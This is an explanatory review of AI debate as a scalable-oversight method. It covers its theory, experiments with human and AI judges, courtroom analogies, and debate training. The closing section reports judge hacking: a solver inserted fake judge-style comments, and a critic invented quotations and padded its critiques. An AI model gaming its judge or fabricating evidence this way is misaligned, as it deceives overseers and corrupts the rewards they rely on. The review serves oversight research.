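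The protocol deals with omissions by assuming that correct answers to the sub-claims always give the correct answer to the main claim. Suppose only 40 of the 99 papers support Alice's claim and 59 oppose it. She lists the 40 and only 20 of the others, and describes all 60 correctly. Two thirds of the listed papers support her, and Bob could check every one without finding an error. To exclude this case, all parties must agree beforehand on a procedure that rejects any list that violates the assumption, and a debater who offers such a list loses. This may be practical for published papers, because someone can search a database. But there is no database of all the considerations that bear on choosing a supplier or a medical treatment, and a judge who could recognize an incomplete list would already have much of the protection she wanted from an opponent.

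### How much searching is unavoidable

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better on the same problem without further assumptions. If even the best way of splitting up a claim has a sensitivity of ρ at each of d levels, reliably finding a flaw takes on the order of ρ^d checks of the bottom-level questions. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, a procedure that is right at least 90 percent of the time, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least 52 checks. This bound holds even if Bob is honest, shares everything with the judge and can see the whole argument in advance.

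A procedure that makes only a few checks must leave most of an argument's bottom-level answers unexamined. It will rarely check some set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if they were different. In most runs, it will therefore reach the same verdict whether those answers are right or wrong.

These checks include Bob's own predictions of what a person would say, so the judge may not have to answer 52 questions herself. Doubly-efficient debate could reduce her share to one question, but the debaters would then have to work through all 970,299 branches.

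The proof assumes that human judgment is a black box, so the only way to learn how a person would answer a question is to ask them. Earlier theoretical work on debate assumes the same. A protocol that used knowledge of how people reach their judgments might do better. Some of the strongest results about checking a single prover depend on knowing how the checker works internally, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that those methods would carry over to human judges, since they would require something like the source code of human judgment.

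### How little the judge has to read

Searching for an error can take a lot of work even if the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) measures the judge's share of the work by "debate query complexity", the smallest number of bits she must read from the question and the transcript to decide correctly.

In the paper's method, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob gives the number of a step he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, Alice's result for the step and the two values Alice calculated it from. For a computation with a million steps, Bob's number takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in all. For a trillion steps, she reads 43. The paper proves that debates can settle every question in PSPACE even when the number of bits the judge reads grows only with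 the logarithm of the question's length.

She can't read much less than that. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, she has to read about 20 bits, and choosing them at random would reduce that by at most three. The paper says verifying an input of that size takes around 20 bits "regardless of the computational complexity", but by its own formula the number rises slowly as the computation gets longer.

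The result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and it puts no limit on how much Alice may write. Bob has to find the wrong step, which an obfuscated argument prevents him from doing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could read so little if the debaters had limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models would follow the predicted pattern.

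### What has been tried with real models

The evidence for these protocols is almost entirely mathematical. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had a computer check a formal version of one of the main theorems about doubly-efficient debate. This makes a mistake in that proof unlikely, but it doesn't show that a model can be trained to debate this way. Li and colleagues report no experiments with their protocol. The closest practical use they mention is training models to do mathematics, where one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism.

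Prover-estimator debate has been tried at least once. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models as prover and estimator on long reading tasks with known answers. They designed the rewards to match the theory, but the training failed. They blame a mismatch between the equilibrium the theory describes and the behavior this kind of training produces, and don't think larger models alone would fix it.

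It is also unclear how many real arguments are stable. Commenting on the 2025 announcement, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The physics arguments that first revealed the problem depended on many steps all being right, and both newer protocols reject arguments of that kind. All of these proofs also assume that the judge's answers to the simplest questions are correct, or correct on average, so they don't protect against systematic errors by the judge.

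## What a second AI advocate does for a judge's accuracy

The debates researchers have run with real judges are much simpler than those in the proofs. These experiments measure how often a second advocate helps a judge find the right answer, but they can't show whether debate would work on an argument with a million steps.

### How the experiments work

The experimenters choose a question with two possible answers, one of which they know is correct. Often the question is about a text that the debaters can read and the judge can't. Each debater gets one answer to defend. The debaters are usually copies of the same model, so neither answer has a more skillful advocate. They argue for a fixed number of rounds, often three, and in many studies they write at the same time so that neither benefits from speaking last. The judge then picks an answer. In some studies she also answers before the debate,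 which shows whether it changed her mind.

Suppose a judge who hasn't read a story has to say why a character in it left home. One debater says the character was afraid of his brother and quotes a line where he admits it. The other says the character left to take a job in the city and quotes the letter offering it. The letter is genuine, but the character turned the job down two pages later. A judge who heard only the second debater would probably believe the character left for the job. If the judge hears both, the first debater can quote the refusal.

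In the consultancy version, the lone advocate usually defends the wrong answer half the time. This matches the debates, which give the right and wrong answers equal time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge, although few people would keep asking a model that was wrong half the time.

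### Early results and the hidden text

The early results seemed to conflict. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading debates of one or two turns did not make people more accurate on hard reading-comprehension questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate before judges who saw only the excerpts of the text that the debaters chose to reveal. The judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. Many of the mistakes in consultancies happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues then found that debates between language models also helped when only the debaters had the text.

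In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges and included tasks where the judges had the same information as the debaters. When only the debaters had the source text, judges did better with a debate than when they answered directly. Results on the other tasks were mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, debate could even reduce accuracy on those tasks if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters.

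Kenton and colleagues also let the advocates choose which answer to defend. Judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy, so assigning consultants answers they would have rejected doesn't fully explain debate's advantage.

Hiding a text from the judge is a limited test of whether debate can help people supervise more capable systems. A judge who could read the text might not need the debaters at all, and Kenton and colleagues argue that debaters should ideally differ from the judge in ability as well as information. But the setup is a good model of one-sided truthful argument, because the manager choosing a supplier can't read the advocate's file either. It favors debate in one respect, since both debaters have the whole text and can see what the other leaves out.

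### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate helps people who already hold strong views. Half of their 68 participants accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19, and half were skeptical of it. The participants judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles, including one about whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant. It had relevant sources to cite in each role, and the judges could question it between rounds.

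The judges finished at 70.1 percent accuracy after debate, a gain of about 7 points, and at 60.0 percent after consultancy, a slight loss. Judges with mainstream views accounted for most of the difference. They improved from 64.2 to 71.1 percent with debate and fell from 63.4 to about 56 percent with consultancy. The skeptics improved with both, from 62.0 to 69.0 percent with debate and from 59.3 to 64.3 percent with consultancy. The difference between the skeptics' two final scores could be due to chance.

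Debate helped mainly by protecting answers that were already right. The table groups the judgments by people's initial confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Initial confidence | Right answers abandoned (debate / consultancy) | Wrong answers corrected (debate / consultancy) |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 11.8% / 40.7% | 61.5% / 53.6% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 20.2% / 35.6% | 50.0% / 46.5% |
| Strong (70–100) | 13.1% / 26.7% | 33.3% / 41.9% |

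At every level of confidence, people were significantly less likely to abandon a right answer after a debate than after a consultancy, but none of the differences in how often they corrected a wrong answer were significant. The second advocate seems to have done more to stop the first from talking people out of right answers than to help them correct wrong ones.

Judges also had a better sense of when they were right after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50 percent confidence would score 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so judges in consultancy would have scored better by reporting 50 percent every time.

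### How reliable a consultant has to be

The comparison depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong. Rahman and colleagues report their consultancy results separately for right and wrong consultants. Their figures imply that a consultant defending the true answer raised accuracy from 62 to 84 percent, while one defending the false answer lowered it from 61 to 37 percent. If people reacted the same way to a consultant that was right more often, their accuracy would vary with its reliability as follows.

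| How often the consultant is right | Judges' accuracy with the consultant | Judges' accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 60% | 65% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 75% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% |

The last column doesn't change, because both answers always have an advocate in a debate. These judges would be more accurate with a consultant that is right more than about 70 percent of the time than they were with the debate, and probably more accurate still if they knew its record and trusted it accordingly.

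The usual baseline is still fair for some purposes. A generally reliable advisor may be wrong on the questions where it gains from misleading the user, such as which insurance plan to buy. On those questions, it may be right even less often than the baseline consultant, which is right half the time. Researchers who want to use debate to train models also have to decide what to measure. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for alignment and proposes one based on differences in the agents' scores.

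### Judges who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues published their comparison in October 2026. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, rather than hiding a text from the judges. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. About half of the 507 participants began with a false belief about the topic. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed, for example, is likely to accept the false statement that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and each participant judged a single case.

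The human judges' accuracy rose 16 points with debate, from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while their slight decline with consultancy was too small to distinguish from chance. But some of the gain with debate need not mean that people learned the right answer. If debate had only made them doubt a false belief and guess, they would have reached 50 percent. Only the last 7 or 8 points have to reflect arguments that favored the true statement.

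Another group read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different part of the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, nearly the same rate as people who answered the question they had just seen debated. This was not significantly above chance, so it does not establish that the debate changed their view of the whole topic.

Judges' confidence helped show which verdicts to trust. Of the people who had read a debate on the question they were answering, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3 percent were right. Accuracy was 74 percent among those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after the debate. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75 percent and excluded almost three quarters of the judgments.

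### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges would do better than one. The judges never actually voted together, so the researchers grouped their individual judgments and counted each one as a vote. Under majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. Weighted voting counts each vote in proportion to the judge's confidence, so one judge at 90 outvotes two at 40. This method gave the highest accuracy for human judges, rising from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it.

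Some participants also discussed the debate with other people for several minutes. Their accuracy had risen from 52.0 to 63.0 percent when they read the two advocates' debate, and it was 62.2 percent after the discussion, so the discussion added no measurable gain.

Discussion could make judges less accurate when they were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Carro and colleagues gave some copies a true belief about the topic and others a false one. Requiring three copies to agree on a verdict lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. The drop came from panels in which two of the three copies had started with the true belief. Accuracy on those panels fell from 92.6 to 81.9 percent.

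On panels that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong, unless the panel mixed different models.

| Panel | Minority judges with the true belief who gave in | Minority judges with the false belief who gave in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 judges, different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
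| 7 judges, different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive than true ones when all the judges are alike. That would count against the conjecture that lies are harder to defend than to refute. But they also suggest that the models may have committed more strongly to the false beliefs, even though the instructions were the same. The difference between single-model and mixed panels was statistically significant only for panels of seven. Each judge on the mixed panels also had a different demographic persona, so the variety of models may not explain their results.

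### AI models as judges

Training models through debate would require far more verdicts than people could supply, so a developer would probably use weaker AI models as judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped some of these judges and harmed others. The figures below are for models that were not instructed to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
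|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these judges had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so the true side could give them little new information, but the false side could still mislead them. Carro and colleagues think debate helps a judge most when it supplies missing information, rather than when it has to change an existing belief.

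In a test of the second situation, Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to hold a false belief. Its accuracy then fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent with debate but rose from 11 to 21 percent with consultancy, possibly because a debate always supplies arguments for the belief the judge already has, whereas a consultant assigned the true answer challenges it unopposed. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, given similar instructions, improved from 3.5 to 20.2 percent with debate. These results are hard to interpret because the models were told both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they heard strong enough reasons.

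In the COVID-19 study, AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8 percent for AI judges without such a persona and 70.1 percent for people.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for why debate helps some AI judges and not others. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. Another, the critic, decided for itself whether to agree. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, then judged whether the solution was correct. The study compared this with open consultancy, in which the same proposer defended its solution without a critic.

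Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 rather than plain accuracy because a judge who approves everything can score well on accuracy. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is 70 percent accurate without having checked anything. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of solutions she puts in that category that belong there) and recall (the share of solutions that belong there that she finds). The judge who approves everything gets an F1 score of 82 percent for correct solutions and zero for incorrect ones, so her macro-F1 is 41 percent.

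The critic raised this score substantially in three of the five model pairings. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
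| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. The judge tended to summarize the disagreement instead of working out who was right.

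A good critic might point out an input for which a program gives the wrong output, and the judge can work through that case itself. In the three successful pairings, the critic lowered the judge's rate of approving incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points without making it reject many more correct ones. On the programming problems, a second independent consultant did not help the judge as much as the critic did.

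Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Judges who read only the opening statements agreed 94 to 99 percent of the time with judges who read the full debate. In the theory of debate, by contrast, much of the true side's advantage comes from pursuing a disagreement over many rounds. These problems may have been simple enough for a single objection to settle them.

In the successful pairings, the judge's score was also within 3 points of the critic's own. The judge did about as well as its critic, so someone who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly. The experiment doesn't test how well a judge would resist a deceptive critic, because the critics could agree with a correct answer.

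Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which condition mattered. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing also shrank to 7.3 points under simpler instructions. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update that adds mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues say debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability. The emphasis differs from that of the original paper, which found that the judge's raw ability did not predict which pairings would benefit.

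### When the judge cannot follow the argument

When debate has helped, the opponent could usually offer something specific that the judge lacked and could check, such as a line from the story, a scientific source or an input that breaks a program. Carro and colleagues' human judges are a partial exception, since they saw only the debaters' arguments. If a question is too hard for the judge to assess either side's best point, a second advocate may only add another argument she doesn't understand.

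In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on expert-level questions from three benchmarks, using cases where two strong models gave different answers and one of them was right. When the models had to keep defending their first answers, weaker AI judges picked the right one 49.2 percent of the time, no better than chance.

Jiang and colleagues then had each model look for the crux, the particular premise or step on which the two disagreed, instead of trying to win. Each model could also adopt the other's answer. The judges' accuracy rose to 62.1 percent.

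The judge can benefit from this without understanding the subject. Suppose that in 100 cases the models end up agreeing on the right answer 45 times and on the wrong one 20 times, and still disagree in the other 35. A judge who accepts whatever they agree on and guesses in the rest will be right about 62 times. But when the models agree on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge no longer hears anyone defend the right one.

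The method also assumes that the models follow their instructions and reason honestly. It therefore helps get more out of sincere experts but offers little protection against advisors with aims of their own. If two advisors both earned a commission from supplier B, they would have no disagreement to resolve, and the manager might take their agreement as a sign that B was the better choice.

### Two accurate cases

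Nearly all of these experiments set a true answer against a false one, so the debater defending the true answer often has a false statement or a bad inference to expose. Few experiments have tested two selective but accurate cases on an open question. In the COVID-19 study, a debater on the wrong side could build part of its case from real research, but each claim under debate was still either true or false.

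Accuracy is also too coarse a measure for this problem. It counts a manager who is 98 percent sure of supplier A as fully successful, although the evidence supports only 80 percent. To detect her overconfidence, an experimenter would have to compare her belief after hearing both sides with the probability that the complete evidence supports.

The forum post *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes an experiment that isolates the selection of evidence. It adapts the game in which Irving and colleagues' programs revealed pixels to a judge. Here the judge is a small image classifier that sees only 4 of the 36 squares in a picture. As in the original game, the advocates can choose which evidence to show but can't fake it.

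At first, the judge was trained only on randomly chosen squares, so it treated the advocates' squares as random too. As a lone advocate searched harder for persuasive squares, the judge's accuracy at naming the class of image fell on all six image sets, by 3.1 to 22.8 percent. When an opponent also chose squares, accuracy stayed roughly level. But debate did at most 2.9 percent better than a lone advocate that revealed squares at random, so the opponent mostly limited the damage from one-sided selection.

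With a lone advocate, the judge was much more accurate when it had trained on squares that advocates had chosen. On handwritten digits, a judge that never heard which digit the advocate had named was right 95.8 percent of the time with one advocate and at most 92.3 percent with two. With four random squares, accuracy had been 60.6 percent. The judge had learned what an advocate's choices revealed, much as the skeptical buyer of the graded machine learns from what a seller shows her. Knowing which advocate had shown each square also helped, since a judge trained without that information was right at most 87.0 percent of the time with two advocates.

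The lone advocate's goal in this game was unusual, however, because it had to make the judge confident in whichever digit it named and was free to name the right one. A car dealer, by contrast, has to sell the car on his lot, and his customer, unlike the judge, hasn't practiced on thousands of earlier cases.

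## When the more skillful persuader wins

AI debate experiments usually match the two advocates in skill. Carro and colleagues, for example, told both advocates to use "persuasive rhetoric" as well as logic. Real advocates are seldom so evenly matched. One side may have a better lawyer, a better-paid expert or more time to prepare. An advocate may also learn which errors a judge predictably makes and win by exploiting them rather than by being right, which is called judge hacking.

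### Lawyers assigned by chance

A lawyer's effect on a case is hard to measure because good lawyers may attract strong cases. Philadelphia's courts accidentally created a good test. From April 1993, a clerk assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the city's public defenders, and judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compared the outcomes for 3,157 of these defendants, charged between 1994 and 2005.

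Many defendants changed lawyers soon after the assignment, either because of a conflict of interest or because they found the money to hire their own. At the formal arraignment, public defenders represented 59.2 percent of the defendants originally assigned to them and 15.5 percent of the rest. Those who switched may have had unusual cases, so Anderson and Heaton compared defendants by their original assignment and then scaled up the difference. For example, 26.2 percent of the defendants first assigned to private lawyers got life sentences, compared with 19.5 percent of those first assigned to public defenders. The assignment changed the type of lawyer in only about 44 percent of cases, so the 6.7-point gap implies that having a public defender reduced the chance of a life sentence by about 15 points. Adjusting for the charges and the defendant's record raises the estimate to 16 points.

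| Outcome | Average for defendants first assigned private lawyers | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | −3.7 points (could be chance) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | −11.0 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | −16.1 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | −2.6 years |
| Pleaded guilty to at least one charge | 28.1% | +21.3 points |

In relative terms, public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19 percent, life sentences by 62 percent and expected time in prison by 24 percent. The estimate for murder convictions is less certain than the other two. Without the adjustments, the reduction is 5 percentage points and could be due to chance. The adjusted figure is also not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

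Eloquence before a jury probably explains little of this. The judges and lawyers whom Anderson and Heaton interviewed mostly credited preparation. The city paid appointed lawyers a flat fee of $1,333 to prepare a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. They earned more by going to trial but nothing extra for preparing more thoroughly. The public defenders drew salaries, worked in pairs and had their own investigators. They also spent more time with their clients and persuaded more of them to accept plea bargains. Lawyers working alone were more at risk of "defense lawyer syndrome", in which a lawyer comes to overestimate the case for acquittal, much as Spamann's law students did. Anderson had worked for the public defenders' organization, but he had no influence over which defendants it was assigned.

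Skill also varies among lawyers with the same employer and the same pay. Abrams and Yoon (2007), *The Luck of the Draw*, studied 11,866 felony cases that the public defender's office in Las Vegas assigned at random to 76 lawyers. Lawyers with ten more years in the office got sentences that were 1.2 months (17 percent) shorter on average. The rank of a lawyer's law school made no significant difference. Overall, 39 percent of clients were locked up. Clients of a lawyer near the top of the office (the 90th percentile) were 14 percentage points less likely to be locked up than clients of one near the bottom (the 10th). Some of that gap would arise by luck, since each lawyer handled only about 156 cases, but the differences among the lawyers were too large for luck to explain them all. In a follow-up, Abrams and Yoon (2008), *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment*,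 could explain twice as much of the variation in sentences when they added the lawyer's identity to the characteristics of the case and the defendant.

Far fewer than 5 percent of the Las Vegas cases went to trial, so these lawyers mostly bargained with prosecutors. More experienced lawyers were less likely to let a client plead guilty to the original charge. The study is therefore good evidence that representation matters, but only indirect evidence about persuading a judge or jury.

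### What different outcomes say about accuracy

Neither study shows which outcomes were right. But if the Philadelphia estimate for murder convictions is correct, in at least 11 of every 100 cases the type of lawyer decided whether the defendant was convicted of murder. The facts of the crime were the same either way, so one of the two possible outcomes was wrong. The public defenders may have saved people who were innocent or guilty of something less than murder, or they may have helped murderers bargain for a lesser charge. This kind of conclusion is harder to draw from the Las Vegas sentences, because a sentence has no single correct length.

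To see when unequal skill does the most damage, suppose that the true side wins 70 percent of the time (odds of 7 to 3) when the advocates are evenly matched, about as often as human judges picked it in the COVID-19 debates. Suppose also that a more skillful advocate multiplies her side's odds of winning by some factor.

| Factor by which the better advocate multiplies her side's odds | True side wins if it has her | True side wins if its opponent has her | Average if chance decides |
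|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal skill) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 82% | 54% | 68% |
| 4 | 90% | 37% | 64% |
| 8 | 95% | 23% | 59% |

The judge's average accuracy falls slowly if chance decides who gets the better advocate, but much faster if the better advocate regularly argues for the wrong side. A company with a defective product has the money and the motive to hire the better advocate, and at a factor of 4 its customers would lose most of the cases they should win.

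### Experts for each side

Courts often hear from expert witnesses, who are supposed to give the same opinion whoever hired them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher scores on two standard risk-assessment instruments, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. With a difference that large, the average prosecution score would be higher than roughly 80 percent of the defense scores.

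The researchers assigned these experts to a side at random. In a real trial, a lawyer can also choose an expert whose views already suit the client, so the gap between opposing experts may be larger. If the two experts' scores miss an honest score by the same amount in opposite directions, a judge could find the honest score by averaging them, but she has no way to know whether they do.

The US Supreme Court's 1993 standard for scientific testimony named cross-examination and contrary evidence among the proper ways to attack weak evidence. Levett and Kovera (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*, tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors recognize weak science. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the defense expert's research was either sound or flawed. In some versions, a prosecution expert replied and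 either criticized the research methods or did not discuss them.

The opposing expert made jurors more skeptical of expert testimony in general and no better at telling sound research from flawed research. Jurors also convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not that expert had discussed the methods. Suppose that without an opposing expert, jurors would believe 60 percent of experts, good or bad. An opposing expert who taught them to recognize bad science might leave trust in the good experts at 60 percent and cut trust in the bad ones to 20. One who only made them suspicious would cut both to 40, and a party with sound science would lose as much as a party without it.

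Competing experts were more helpful in Boudreau and McCubbins's 2008 experiment, especially when they faced a penalty for lying or a chance that someone would verify what they said. These experts knew the right answer and only had to decide whether to reveal it. Levett and Kovera's jurors had to judge the quality of a study, which many may have been unable to do even after someone explained the flaw. A penalty for lying also doesn't deter an expert from making only true statements and leaving out studies with contrary results.

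### Detective stories with the same facts on both sides

A better advocate usually finds better evidence, which makes it hard to tell how much the way she argues contributes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, separated the two with four detective stories whose culprits were known. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had the whole story and had to keep to its facts. Each of the 369 human judges, who had not read the story, read one debate and chose the suspect they thought was guilty.

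Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to include one of four devices:

- anchoring, which makes use of people's tendency to stay close to the first information they receive
- logical fallacies, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim
- technical or legal-sounding jargon that adds no information
- extra length

They applied each device to the true side in some versions and to the false side in others, and kept one debate without any device for each story.

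On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an otherwise even case, a side would win about 59 percent of the time if it used a device and about 41 percent if its opponent did. The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant alone, so the experiment can't show which devices work. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so that condition did not test length alone.

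Liu and colleagues selected the debates for their effect on AI judges, so the 8.6 points do not measure the effect of ordinary rhetoric. Six AI models judged each rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict toward the side with the device and none changed in the other direction. Otherwise they generated a new version. The human result is not circular, because the people were a fresh group of judges, but they saw only debates that had already changed at least one AI model's verdict. Training a model to win debates has a similar effect, since it reinforces whatever has persuaded the judge.

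The opponent also had no chance to respond to the device, because Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's speeches. An opponent who could see the new version might have pointed out the fallacy or asked what the jargon meant.

Only 30 percent of judges could say which side had used a device. Those judges chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges. Recognizing the device may have protected them, but they identified the side after giving their verdict, so some may have been finding fault with the side they had already rejected.

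### The order of speaking

In the same experiment, judges chose the first speaker in 63 percent of the debates where that speaker was right and in 59 percent of those where that speaker was wrong, so they were right only 41 percent of the time when the true side spoke second. The large apparent advantage of speaking first may come from the stories themselves. There were only four, and each kept the same speaking order in every version, so the suspects accused by the first speakers may just have looked guiltier.

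When AI models debated moral dilemmas in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the second speaker usually did better. An AI judge may give more weight to the last thing in the transcript, while a person who reads a long case may settle on a suspect early and interpret the rest to fit. Neither explanation is established. For someone designing a debate, the safest assumption is that order may matter and that the favored position depends on the judge.

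### Training a model against its judge

If developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, it can learn the judge's habits much faster than a trial lawyer, who may need years. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behavior that earned a high reward more likely. When the reward comes from another AI model's verdict, the first model can earn more either by giving better answers or by finding answers that the judge wrongly accepts. The second is a form of reward hacking called judge hacking.

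In an encouraging early result, Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that judges became more accurate when models were trained to win debates about a text, with each debater defending the wrong answer half the time (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). They found no such improvement from training a lone consultant to be persuasive. The debate result agrees with Khan and colleagues' finding about more persuasive debaters.

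A larger experiment at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic could prevent judge hacking during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed unchanged throughout. In the baseline, a solver wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor. In the debate version, a critic argued that the solution was wrong before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. The same model was trained in both roles. The researchers had an answer key but used it only for measurement.

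Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments written as if by the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained these comments, and by the 60 percent mark nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the solver did not develop these tricks, and the judge's verdicts kept agreeing with the answer key for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic. A model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. The gain was small, and training with a critic took more steps to reach its peak, but accuracy then stayed near that peak. This stability is more useful than the gain because, on a task without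 an answer key, nobody would know when accuracy had started to fall and training should stop.

The critic also exploited the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words, but they think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. Even with a limit, the critic came to dispute ambiguities in the wording of a problem as well as real gaps in the reasoning. Some versions of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely by the end, because it earned votes only when the judge rejected the solution.

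The critic behaved worse before a weaker judge, which had to answer in fewer than 50 words without reasoning first. The critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. When the solver was given a rebuttal, the weaker judge was nearly as accurate as the stronger judge had been without one, although the solver used its rebuttals partly to accuse the critic in capital letters. Adding a rebuttal did not make the stronger judge more accurate.

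In a further test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic on a fixed set of solutions. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic can therefore correctly classify a solution as wrong and still fail to convince the judge. This is a problem for the hope that lies are easier to refute than to defend, since the refutation has to work on the particular judge.

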